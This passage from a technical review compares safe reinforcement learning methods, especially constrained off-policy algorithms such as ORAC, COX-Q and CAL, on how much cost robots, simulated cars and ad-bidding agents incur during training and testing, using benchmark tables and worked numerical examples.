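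How λ changes depends on whether the algorithm sets it from a cost critic or from measured episodes. A cost critic evaluates the target policy, so an accurate critic predicts a cost of 10 and λ falls. Measured episodes include the random actions and have a cost of 30, so λ rises until the robot keeps further from the hazards, much as Sarsa's agent keeps away from the cliff. This brings the training cost within the limit, but the final policy is then more cautious than necessary once the random actions stop.

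Standard off-policy methods all act somewhat differently in training than in tests. DDPG and TD3 add noise to the actor's output during training and leave it out in tests. SAC samples its actions during training, but researchers often test it with the average action. Many training runs also begin with purely random actions. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) used 50,000 of them in its *Safety-Gymnasium* experiments with off-policy methods.

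Eckel and colleagues also built a small test problem in which the agent has 50 steps to get as close as it can to the centre of a circle. A forbidden zone surrounds the centre. Each step in the zone adds 1 to the episode's cost, which has a limit of 5. The table shows the results for the hardest version, averaged over three training runs. SAC-LB is a version of SAC that replaces λ with a smooth barrier function. The last column gives the longest unbroken stay in the zone as a share of the episode, averaged over the worst tenth of data-collection rounds.

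| Algorithm | Learns | Cost per episode, all of training | Cost in final tests | Longest stay in the zone, last third of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | On-policy | 10.5 | 9.0 | 19% |
| CPO | On-policy | 5.5 | 8.3 | 20% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 9.5 | 6.3 | 47% |
| SAC-LB | Off-policy | 5.5 | 0.0 | 56% |
| WCSAC | Off-policy | 5.5 | 0.0 | 50% |

The training averages include the earliest and worst policies, so some gap between the two cost columns is expected. The last column is harder to explain this way. Late in training, SAC-LB and WCSAC still had episodes in which the agent stayed in the zone for about half the episode without a break, although their final policies were almost perfectly safe. The measure even favours the off-policy methods, because it takes the worst of ten episodes in each on-policy round but only one episode in each off-policy round.

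The pattern did not hold everywhere. When a simple robot had to drive to goals, SAC-Lagrangian's longest violations late in training were shorter than those of both on-policy methods. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, they were far longer, at 97% of the episode against 18% for CPO. But SAC-Lagrangian's final policy was also unsafe on that task, so exploration was not the only cause.

### Optimism about reward

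Random noise is also an inefficient way to explore. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses in SAC and TD3. First, their noise is equally likely to push an action in either of two opposite directions, although recent policies have usually explored one of them already. Second, they use the lower of two reward critics' estimates, which can discourage the actor from trying unfamiliar actions. Suppose both critics value a familiar action at 10, but one values an unfamiliar action at 6 and the other at 12. The actor avoids the unfamiliar action because its lower estimate is 6, so the agent never finds out which critic was right.

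Their algorithm, optimistic actor-critic, keeps the lower estimate for learning but explores with an upper one:

Q_UB(s, a) = mean(Q₁, Q₂) + β · std(Q₁, Q₂)

The unfamiliar action has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so with β = 1 its upper estimate is 12, and the agent now has a reason to try it. At every step, the algorithm shifts the actor's average action in the direction that raises Q_UB fastest. The random spread around the average stays the same.

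A cap δ on the KL divergence between the exploration policy and the target policy limits the size of the shift. With a one-dimensional action, the largest allowed shift is √(2δ) standard deviations of the policy's noise, or one standard deviation for δ = 0.5. Ciosek and colleagues limit the shift because data from a very different policy can destabilise the critics, a large shift is more likely to produce a disastrous action, and their straight-line approximation of Q_UB is accurate only near the current action.

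The method learned a simulated humanoid task with fewer samples than earlier algorithms, but it does not account for cost. In many safe RL problems the unsafe action is also the rewarding one, such as taking a shortcut through a hazard or exceeding the speed limit, so an agent that follows reward alone will choose it. Uncertainty makes this worse. A robot that has learned to avoid hazards has little recent data from inside them, so its reward critics' estimates may differ most there, and the optimistic estimate is then highest in the places the target policy should avoid.

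### ORAC: optimism about cost as well

A cautious estimate of cost would counter this pull, but too much caution can also stop an agent from learning. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze with two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4. The short one usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is there. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, under the limit of 5. An agent that limits the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long route.

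WCSAC, which imposes this stricter limit, found the long route in only six of ten training runs. With a 10% chance of a guard, it found it in three. In the other runs it settled on a poor policy, sometimes taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute these failures to overestimating the long route's cost, an error the agent can't correct if it never tries that route.

Their algorithm, ORAC, trains its actor as WCSAC does but explores with the upper estimate of reward and a lower estimate of cost. Several cost critics each predict quantiles, and ORAC subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from each quantile before averaging the worst outcomes. It then shifts the action in the direction that most improves

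Q_R,UB(s, a) − w · Q_C,LB(s, a),  with w = max(0, λ + Q_C,LB − d)

The weight w changes from step to step. With λ = 0.5 and d = 1, w is 0.2 when the optimistic cost is 0.7 and 0.9 when it is 1.4. The agent therefore gives reward more priority when it estimates that its cost is below d.

ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in eight of ten when it was 10%. The designers had also placed a small bonus along the long route because agents in early experiments did not explore it enough. The benefit was smaller on two *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. In one where a robot had to press buttons, the average over the worse half of episodes was limited to 10. ORAC averaged 9.6 and WCSAC 11.9, with nearly equal reward, but both figures varied by about 3 between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use with occasional power cuts, ORAC earned more reward than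 WCSAC, and both stayed within the limit.

These costs were all measured during testing. ORAC does not enforce the limit while it collects data, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it aims for safe policies at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. Using the lower cost estimate can lead the agent to take unsafe actions. If the critics' average prediction is 1.2 and their disagreement is 0.4, subtracting the disagreement once gives 0.8, so ORAC treats an action that probably breaks a limit of 1 as if it were within the limit. The published formula also shifts actions a lot early on. An action with one control moves four standard deviations at the start of training, and this falls steadily to zero by the end.

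### COX-Q's exploration rule

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to apply the cost limit during data collection as well. Like ORAC, COX-Q shifts the actor's average action, but it chooses the shift's direction and length separately.

If the critics' average prediction of future cost is within the limit d, the constraint is not active, and the agent follows the optimistic reward estimate alone. The pseudocode differs slightly in that it still includes the cost term, weighted by λ.

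If the predicted cost exceeds the limit d, COX-Q starts from the usual direction, the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. This direction can still raise cost when the reward term dominates, so COX-Q checks that it neither lowers the optimistic reward estimate nor raises the optimistic cost estimate. If the direction fails either check, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest one that passes both.

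Suppose the robot can accelerate and can steer away from a hazard, with equal noise on the two controls. Acceleration raises reward at a rate of 2 and cost at a rate of 2. Steering away raises reward at a rate of 1 and lowers cost at a rate of 1. With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is 1 part acceleration to 1.5 parts steering, which raises cost at a rate of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5. The nearest acceptable direction is 0.8 parts acceleration to 1.6 parts steering, which keeps cost level and still raises reward.

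COX-Q then sets the length of the shift by checking how much the shift would raise the average predicted cost. If the predicted cost is 0.8, the limit is 1, and a full shift would add 0.5, COX-Q takes only 40% of the shift, which brings the prediction up to the limit. If the prediction is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the length is zero. A shift that lowers the predicted cost keeps its full length.

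Finally, COX-Q rescales the maximum length of the shift using the measured cost of recent transitions. This is meant to allow longer shifts when recent cost is below the limit and shorter ones when it is above, but the published formula would do the reverse, presumably because of a sign error.

The last step matters because the check on length can miss two sources of cost. A cost critic predicts the cost of taking one unusual action and then returning to the target policy, but an exploring robot shifts its next action too. Many small shifts, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a higher cost than any single prediction included. The rule also doesn't reduce the policy's random noise, so a robot beside a hazard can still move into it when the shift is zero. Measured cost includes both effects, but only after they have occurred.

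### When the rule made a difference

Li's group first tested COX-Q on Safe Velocity, a set of tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for moving fast but incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed threshold. The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, each run with ten random seeds. The main text gives the cost limit as 5 per 1,000 steps, but the appendix gives 25, so it is unclear how strict the tests were.

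COX-Q's training cost stayed near or below the limit for all four robots and was best controlled in the middle and later parts of training. Each of the other off-policy methods had a higher training cost on at least one robot. On the humanoid, the baselines had almost no cost, but only because they never learned to walk fast enough to break the speed limit. The comparison with ORAC is less direct. Its code was not available and its original design was unstable on these tasks, so the researchers gave it COX-Q's type of critics.

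In the ablation, most of the gain in reward came from the critics. COX-Q's and ORAC's exploration rules both raised training cost compared with no special exploration, but COX-Q's rule kept it within the limit. The version without special exploration was therefore the safest of the three during training on these tasks. The argument for COX-Q's rule is that it allows directed exploration while controlling training cost. In simulated driving, it also led to far fewer unsafe events during training than ORAC's rule.

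The rule suits speed tasks because reward and cost conflict near the threshold, where going slightly faster earns more reward but may also break the limit. In navigation, the reward and cost gradients seldom conflicted, and when a robot had to push an object, they conflicted in fewer than 2% of the first 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparse obstacles. They also suggest that because rewards and costs are both rare, most gradients are close to zero and point in largely random directions.

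The rule depends on an accurate cost critic, as its designers acknowledge. If the true cost in the earlier example is 1.3 when the critic predicts 0.8, COX-Q still allows a partial shift, which raises the true cost to 1.5. Such errors are most likely early in training, when the agent also explores most. The critics' disagreement may be unreliable too, because they all learn from the same pooled predictions and so can give similar estimates for actions that none of them was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest combining the rule with a learned model of the environment or with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a system can still avoid danger.

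### Learning from a cautious controller

Separating the two policies can also make training safer, because a conventional controller or a careful human can collect the data for an off-policy agent. The agent can then learn a better policy from these cautious actions without trying risky ones itself. An on-policy method cannot do this, because it has to run each version of its policy to improve it.

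*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, April 2026) builds a method around this idea. It requires that training never visit an unsafe state, which is much stricter than limiting expected cost. A fixed behaviour policy, π_b, collects all the data. This policy must stay within a set of safe states and act with some randomness, but it need not be good at the task. The method has no cost critic and no Lagrange multiplier.

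Ordinary Q-learning would be risky with such data, because the maximum in its target may pick a dangerous action that never appears there. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with a choice of action probabilities that pays a penalty for departing from π_b:

r + γ max over π of { Σₐ π(a|s′) Q(s′, a) − τ KL(π, π_b) }

The best π has a known form, which simplifies the target to

r + γ τ ln Σₐ π_b(a|s′) exp( Q(s′, a) / τ )

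After training, the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / τ). Before computing any of this, the method mixes a little uniform randomness into π_b so that every action has a positive probability. The original π_b still collects the data.

Suppose the controller always drives around a hazard, and the mixing gives driving through it a probability of 1%. The network correctly values driving around at 1 but wrongly values driving through at 2. Ordinary Q-learning would use 2 in its target. With τ = 0.5, the new target uses about 1.03, and the final policy drives through the hazard 7% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the target uses 1.54, and the policy drives through 99.6% of the time. The penalty can limit the effect of an error in the Q-values, but only if τ is large enough relative to the error. A very large τ makes the agent copy the controller and learn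 nothing.

Lim and colleagues prove that this update, like the ordinary Bellman update, shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so it has a unique solution. When there are only a few actions, the method doesn't need an actor, which makes it one of the few value-based methods in safe RL. For continuous actions, the method first trains the Q-function and then fits a policy network to it.

The first test was a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, where π_b gave zero probability to any move into a hole. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning learned better policies than π_b from the data it collected, but the new method learned faster and varied less across its five runs. The untried moves into holes kept their initial value of zero. This is harmless when the only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, but if every step carried a penalty, it would cause the same problem as CPQ's zero for unsafe futures.

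The second test was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with any angle above 9° counted as unsafe. The behaviour policy, π_b, was a neural network that imitated a PID controller, with added randomness. When the cart could only move left or right, the new method reached the best possible score, while most of the four applicable baselines failed or were unstable. The new method also learned steadily with continuous forces when π_b imitated the controller. In the most restricted settings, where it relied on an imperfect estimate of π_b, it was too cautious and scored poorly, while some baselines did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Among policies with a perfect score, those learned by the new method had the smallest maximum pole angles.

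These experiments provide limited evidence about safety. Keeping the pole upright is both the goal and the safety requirement, so the agent never had to give up reward to stay safe. The baselines were ordinary RL and offline RL methods without cost constraints, so the experiments don't show how the method compares with CPQ or a constrained SAC.

The main assumption, that a safe behaviour policy exists, holds only for some problems. Engineers have good controllers for balancing poles and keeping cars in lanes, but often not for the tasks that make RL attractive. Lim and colleagues call the assumption "primarily conceptual" and accept a small chance of visiting unsafe states in practice. Their method also reverses the usual gap between training and test cost. Training can be entirely safe, but the learned policy could cause an accident when it is first tested because it has never acted in the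 environment.

### Learning about danger without visiting it

If the behaviour policy never enters a hazard, every stored transition has a cost of zero. A cost critic trained on this data can fit it perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, including inside the hazards. The agent therefore needs another source of information about danger, or an assumption to replace it.

The simplest assumption is that anything unfamiliar is unsafe, and Safe-Support Q-learning and CPQ roughly follow it. This protects the agent but also keeps it out of safe states that nobody has visited. A less restrictive assumption is that danger changes gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an agent that uses this assumption to expand its safe region step by step. Suppose a state needs a safety score of at least 0.5, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre.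 If the agent knows that its current state scores between 0.6 and 0.9, a state one metre away must score at least 0.5 and is safe to enter. A state two metres away might score only 0.4, so the agent can't enter it yet. But if the current state turns out to score 0.9, the state two metres away must score at least 0.7. The agent therefore visits safe states whose exact scores could let it enter more states, starting with those whose scores are most uncertain.

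This works for hazards that develop gradually, such as a slope that gets steeper or a motor that gets hotter. In Safety Gym, the cost gives no warning of a hazard because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the circle. The robot's distance sensors could provide that warning, but only if someone has already specified for the agent what a hazard looks like.

Another approach is to explore with a safe policy in reserve. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which learns a model of the environment that includes the model's own uncertainty. The agent explores optimistically and returns to a conservative policy when the model's pessimistic prediction makes this necessary. Wendl et al. prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and eventually finds an optimal policy, and they also test the method on real hardware. Like Safe-Support Q-learning, SOOPER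 needs a conservative policy to begin with, but its agent can gather data beyond what that policy would collect.

*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the reward so that a SAC agent keeps moving along the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent did this while still heading for its goal. However, the researchers supplied the exact uncertainty at every point, which a real agent would have to estimate.

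If some violations are unavoidable, an agent may learn more from short ones than from long ones. Eckel and colleagues argue that brief crossings show the critic where the edge of a hazard is, while a long stay inside does more harm and adds less information. A limit on total cost doesn't distinguish between them, since ten separate one-step crossings add the same cost as ten steps in a row inside the hazard.

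An off-policy agent can also learn from accidents it didn't cause, such as crashes in a simulator or in an earlier robot's logs. It can replay one recorded collision in many batches, whereas an on-policy agent would have to crash again to get the same information for a later policy. The recordings help only if they include the sensor readings the agent will use, and they contain little information about kinds of accident that have not yet happened.

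## What the scarcity costs in practice

When an agent trains in the real world, the harm it does depends on how long it trains as well as how safely it behaves. A robot held exactly at the limit of 25 accumulates 250,000 hazard steps over ten million training steps, but only 25,000 if its method needs one million. Sample efficiency is therefore a safety property. When sample-efficient methods are scarce, robots collide more during training, or engineers never attempt some tasks because training would do too much damage.

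### Total harm and the rate of harm

Kuznetsov makes this argument for off-policy methods in general, but it holds only if their cost per episode doesn't rise too far. An agent that needs a tenth of the data does less total harm as long as its average cost per episode is less than ten times as high. If it averages 100 hazard steps per episode over one million steps, the total is 100,000, well below 250,000.

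That agent's cost is also four times the limit of 25. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If each hazard step causes a little wear on the robot, the total number of hazard steps matters. If the limit comes from a permit that allows a certain number of incidents per month, the rate matters, and finishing training early does not make up for exceeding it. The learned policy's cost matters too, because the policy may run for years after training ends.

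### What the OmniSafe scores show

OmniSafe's developers published scores for on-policy and off-policy methods under the same cost limit of 25, but after different amounts of training. The on-policy methods had ten million steps. The off-policy methods had one million on most speed-limited robots and three million on navigation tasks and the humanoid, which the developers suspected had not fully learned to run after one million.

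The table compares five algorithms on three tasks. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. Ant has a four-legged robot and Hopper a one-legged robot, both with a speed limit. The numbers are means and standard deviations.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Hopper reward | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.5 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 3,099 ± 79 | 14.1 ± 3.4 | 1,714 ± 18 | 13.4 ± 5.8 |
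| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 ± 7.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 3,262 ± 80 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 962 ± 753 | 14.0 ± 19.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 ± 3.8 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 3,042 ± 181 | 19.5 ± 20.2 | 1,392 ± 269 | 11.2 ± 10.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 21.5 ± 7.0 | 19.2 ± 9.7 | 1,897 ± 1,214 | 5.7 ± 7.8 | 963 ± 292 | 20.2 ± 28.5 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 25.3 ± 2.7 | 28.0 ± 15.8 | 1,944 ± 759 | 63.3 ± 46.9 | 929 ± 389 | 40.7 ± 31.0 |

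On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian got slightly more reward than the three on-policy methods and had the lowest cost, with 30% of their data. These differences are small compared with the spreads, so it is safer to call SAC-Lagrangian about as good as the on-policy methods than to call it better. On Ant, both off-policy methods got about 60% of the on-policy reward, and TD3-Lagrangian also exceeded the cost limit. On Hopper, both got roughly the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian but much less than CPO.

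The off-policy methods trained on less data than the on-policy ones, so results where they fall behind are harder to interpret than results where they match, because longer training might have closed the gap. An off-policy method that matches an on-policy one has done so with less data, though the on-policy method may not have needed all the data it used, since CPO may have reached its final score long before ten million steps.

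The scores without a cost limit suggest that too little data is only part of the problem. On Ant, ordinary SAC scored 91% as much as PPO with a tenth of the steps, but under the limit, SAC-Lagrangian scored only 58% as much as PPO-Lagrangian. On Hopper, SAC beat PPO by 3,538 to 2,337 without the limit, but the two Lagrangian versions tied under it. A speed limit caps the achievable reward, so the gap on Hopper was likely to narrow somewhat, but the cap can't explain why SAC fell so far behind on Ant. The constraint seems to have removed much of SAC's usual advantage.

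By the end of training, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit on one of the eight tasks that appear in both benchmarks. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded it on two, and TD3-Lagrangian on four. On a simulated cheetah, SAC-Lagrangian earned nearly as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the data and incurred no cost. These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' reading of the benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods have difficulty meeting cost limits. However, the off-policy benchmark leaves out the harder navigation tasks, including PointButton2, where Wu and colleagues saw SAC-Lagrangian fail.

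Neither set of scores includes the cost incurred during training, so we can only guess at the total harm. If each algorithm had incurred its final average cost in every training episode, and every episode had run the full 1,000 steps, CPO would have accumulated about 141,000 units of cost on Ant and TD3-Lagrangian about 63,000, even though TD3-Lagrangian's final policy is far over the limit and CPO's is well within it. But TD3-Lagrangian's final policy incurs 49 more units of cost per episode than CPO's, so its total would catch up with CPO's after about 1,600 episodes of deployment.

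### A driving study with equal data

Li and colleagues directly compared COX-Q with four other algorithms by giving each the same amount of data in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, and counting the accidents. The agent controlled a car's acceleration and steering four times a second in three scenarios: overtaking a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and doing the same at a T-junction. After each turn, the car had to change lanes. Other cars reacted to the agent's driving.

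The agent earned reward for distance travelled and a bonus for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side brought a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. The researchers had tried smaller penalties for less serious events, but the car then tended to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

Each training run lasted 512,000 steps, or about 36 hours of simulated driving. The table shows the number of collisions and road departures during training, excluding the first 5,120 steps, and the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The ORAC tested here is the researchers' own version, which uses the same type of critics as COX-Q.

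| Algorithm | Training events: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Test collisions: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 | 331 | 183 | 195 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 99 | 12 | 21 |

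PPO, the only on-policy method in this study, had the most accidents in every column. Over the three scenarios, it had 14,179 unsafe events in training, against 5,290 for SAC-Lagrangian, the plain off-policy baseline, which does not correct for underestimated cost. After training, PPO's policy collided two and a half times as often as SAC-Lagrangian's.

Off-policy learning didn't guarantee safe training, though. ORAC had 10,641 unsafe events, about 2.7 times as many as CAL, the same ratio as between PPO and SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC ignores the limit when exploring to collect data, and here that mattered about as much as the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning. Collision counts alone also make ORAC's test results look better than they are. In the overtaking scenario, it had slightly fewer collisions than COX-Q but failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds in 887 of 2,000 episodes,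 while COX-Q always finished in time.

CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, 3,958 against 4,582 in total, but COX-Q's final policy was safer. COX-Q had 138 collisions and departures from the road in its 6,000 test episodes, and CAL had 253. At those rates, COX-Q would make up for its 624 extra training events after about 33,000 episodes of deployment. A fleet of cars would complete that many episodes quickly, but a single research vehicle might not do so before its project ended.

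None of the algorithms met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows about one accident in a thousand episodes. COX-Q came closest, at the intersection, with seven times that accident rate. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a nearly unattainable limit so that reward and cost would often conflict and COX-Q's exploration rule would be needed more. The study therefore compares the algorithms' accident rates but provides little evidence about whether they can keep to a realistic limit.

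Each algorithm also had only one training run per scenario, with the same random seed. Two thousand test episodes measure one policy quite precisely, but a second training run might produce a very different policy, as SAC-Lagrangian's spread on Ant suggests. The gap between PPO and SAC-Lagrangian appears in all three scenarios and is probably large enough to persist with more runs, but the gap between CAL and COX-Q may be too small.

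PPO was also at a disadvantage because it ran with OmniSafe's recommended settings for one million steps, which nobody had tuned for traffic, and because it usually needs far more than 512,000 steps. With ten million steps, it might have learned to drive as safely as COX-Q. But it would have had more accidents during training, which matters when training takes place on real roads.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

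A robot buyer probably cares more about how much damage the robot does while learning a useful policy than about how the algorithm scores after a fixed number of steps. Kuznetsov's 2024 benchmark, presented at an AI safety workshop, addresses this by comparing algorithms at the same level of performance. The off-policy algorithms had better safety results than the on-policy ones.

This is the most direct support for the claim that off-policy methods make training safer, and it covers 30 environments instead of three traffic scenarios. But a comparison at equal performance can only include performance levels that both kinds of method reach. If an on-policy method eventually earns more reward than any off-policy method, as CPO does on Hopper in OmniSafe's scores, the comparison can't account for the value of that extra reward.

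Wu and colleagues' experiments with CAL suggest the same. CAL matched the best reward of five on-policy methods that each had five million steps, at least ten times as many as CAL. None of the five met the cost limit on every task. One method earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks but clearly less on the speed-limited robots.

### A trial with weekly updates

Being able to change the policy only rarely can also limit learning, even when data is plentiful. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on a commercial platform that bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers. The policy tries to maximise what advertisers pay while meeting the return on spending promised to each of them. The platform used a fixed policy for a week at a time, generating 51.2 million bidding records, and could update it only between weeks. The trial ran for four weeks and included 47,244 advertisers, who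 switched between the policies under test so that differences between advertisers would not distort the results.

An on-policy method is at a disadvantage in this setting because it gets only one batch of fresh data per week.

The table gives payments, which the researchers rescaled for confidentiality, and the percentage of cases that fell short of the promised return. CVPO is an off-policy method that alternates between finding better action probabilities within the cost limit and fitting the policy to them.

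| Algorithm | Payments: week 1 | Week 4 | Violations: week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 270 | 26 | 30.4% | 22.7% |
| CVPO | 374 | 51 | 31.7% | 20.5% |
| CUP (on-policy) | 433 | 96 | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| SAC with PID | 368 | 58 | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| CAL | 656 | 226 | 30.6% | 17.3% |

CAL brought in the highest payments every week and had the fewest violations in the last two. The payment figures are rescaled, and 0 presumably marks the lowest value in the data, since WCSAC's payments in week 3 appear as exactly 0 although 22.6% of its cases were violations. We therefore can't conclude from the week 4 figures that CAL earned more than twice as much as CUP.

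CUP, the only on-policy method, came second to CAL on payments. It beat the other three off-policy methods every week and had fewer violations than they did in the last three weeks. The trial is therefore better evidence for CAL than for off-policy learning in general. Reusing old data apparently did little to help methods that handled the constraint badly.

Even CAL missed the promised return in about one case in six, partly because this constraint starts out violated and the policy can satisfy it only as sales come in. A missed return costs an advertiser money but injures nobody, so a platform can tolerate violation rates that would be unacceptable for a car.

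### When simulation makes data cheap

One reason not to worry about the shortage is that most robots now learn in simulation, where collisions do no damage. Computing time then matters more than the number of simulation steps, and on-policy methods use computing time efficiently.

Suppose a simulator produces 100,000 steps per second and one network update takes 5 milliseconds. PPO can collect ten million steps in 100 seconds and makes comparatively few updates. An off-policy method collects one million steps in 10 seconds, but at one update per step, the updates take another 83 minutes. CAL usually makes 20 updates per step, which would take 28 hours. On a physical robot that takes 20 steps per second, ten million steps take nearly six days and one million take 14 hours, so CAL finishes well ahead of PPO even with 28 hours of updates.

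*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) says most engineers train robots with PPO in simulation because research on off-policy methods had improved sample efficiency but made algorithms more complicated and training times longer. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, leading algorithms had failed to solve many tasks after 48 hours of training.

Results from FastTD3 suggest that off-policy Q-learning doesn't have to be slow to train. The algorithm runs up to thousands of simulated robots at once and makes only two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 steps, each on a batch of 32,768 transitions. It solved several HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on a single GPU, and it learned to walk in less time than PPO, particularly on rough ground. Its developers suspect that the varied data from so many robots makes off-policy learning more stable.

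SAC was harder to speed up, and the first fast version was unstable. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* by changing the networks, the exploration settings and how the algorithm combines two critics' estimates. Both FastSAC and FastTD3 then trained full humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They were well ahead of PPO, which struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds. The resulting policies also worked on real robots.

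So PPO's advantage in computing time is no longer certain. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that another off-policy method outperformed FastTD3 while taking only about 10% longer over nine tasks. However, a later paper of the same name, *FastDSAC* (2026), warns that large batches and more frequent updates can destabilise value learning and leave networks less able to learn.

These experiments all used fixed penalties, rather than cost limits, to discourage unwanted behaviour. With penalties tuned for PPO, FastTD3 produced a walk with abrupt arm movements that was unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed FastTD3's walk but made PPO's too slow. A limit on jerky movements, for example, would mean the same thing under both algorithms, which is an argument for constraints even when training harms nobody.

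Adding a cost critic to FastSAC or FastTD3 may not be simple. COX-Q and ORAC use quantile critics, which Seo and colleagues found too computationally demanding with very large batches. They instead used critics that assign probabilities to a fixed set of values, and a designer could try the same for cost. Li and colleagues ran COX-Q on 64 simulated robots at once, and on 128 cars in the driving study, so constrained off-policy learning can use parallel simulation at a modest scale. But training in the driving study was so slow that they ran each algorithm only once.

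### What tuning costs

On-policy methods have another advantage if they work without much tuning. An off-policy method that needs ten trial runs of one million steps to find good settings uses as much data as one PPO run of ten million steps. On a physical robot, some trial runs will also be dangerous, because an agent with bad settings may never learn to avoid hazards.

The off-policy methods seem sensitive to their settings. The strength of CAL's squared penalty ranges from 10 on most tasks to 1,000 on two of the robots, and Wu and colleagues also changed the number of updates per step for some robots. They still present CAL's small number of settings as an advantage. Li and colleagues could not find settings that made the original ORAC stable in the driving tasks.

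OmniSafe's scores partly support the view that on-policy methods are steadier. On Ant, the standard deviation of the reward was about 80 for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, compared with 1,214 for SAC-Lagrangian. But PPO-Lagrangian was very erratic on Hopper, and its cost on PointGoal1 had a standard deviation of 35, more than three times SAC-Lagrangian's. Only CPO was steady on all three tasks. The on-policy methods had also trained for longer, which gives slow runs time to catch up.

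A designer can do much of the tuning in simulation and then use the same settings on the real robot. This saves real-world data only if those settings also work there, and even among simulated robots, the strength of CAL's penalty varied a hundredfold.

### Where the shortage matters

If a fast simulator reproduces the dangers well, the shortage of off-policy methods matters little. An engineer can train with PPO for ten million or a hundred million steps, test the final policy as often as necessary, and deploy only that policy. Violations during training affect only simulated robots, so the test cost is what matters, and off-policy methods show no general advantage on it in OmniSafe's results.

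The shortage matters when the simulator is wrong about something that affects safety. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy in simulation, find on the real robot that the simulator models friction or the sensors slightly wrong, correct it and train again. This works for a walking robot because the engineers can measure what went wrong and a fall is usually tolerable. It works less well when the simulator leaves out other people. Li and colleagues give driving in mixed traffic and medical advice as examples where an agent has to learn from real interactions. An agent there may need only a short period of learning after it leaves the simulator, but every step of it carries a risk.

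Seo and colleagues note that PPO's need for fresh data makes it hard to fine-tune a policy during deployment or to start training from human demonstrations. An off-policy method could begin with demonstrations and simulator data in its replay buffer. But it would need a reliable cost critic from the start, which even COX-Q lacked in navigation tasks.

Widely used robot-training frameworks often support only PPO, so a team that trains in simulation and then wants a constrained off-policy method for the real robot has to implement it themselves. The teams most likely to need such a method are also the least able to debug it by trial and error.
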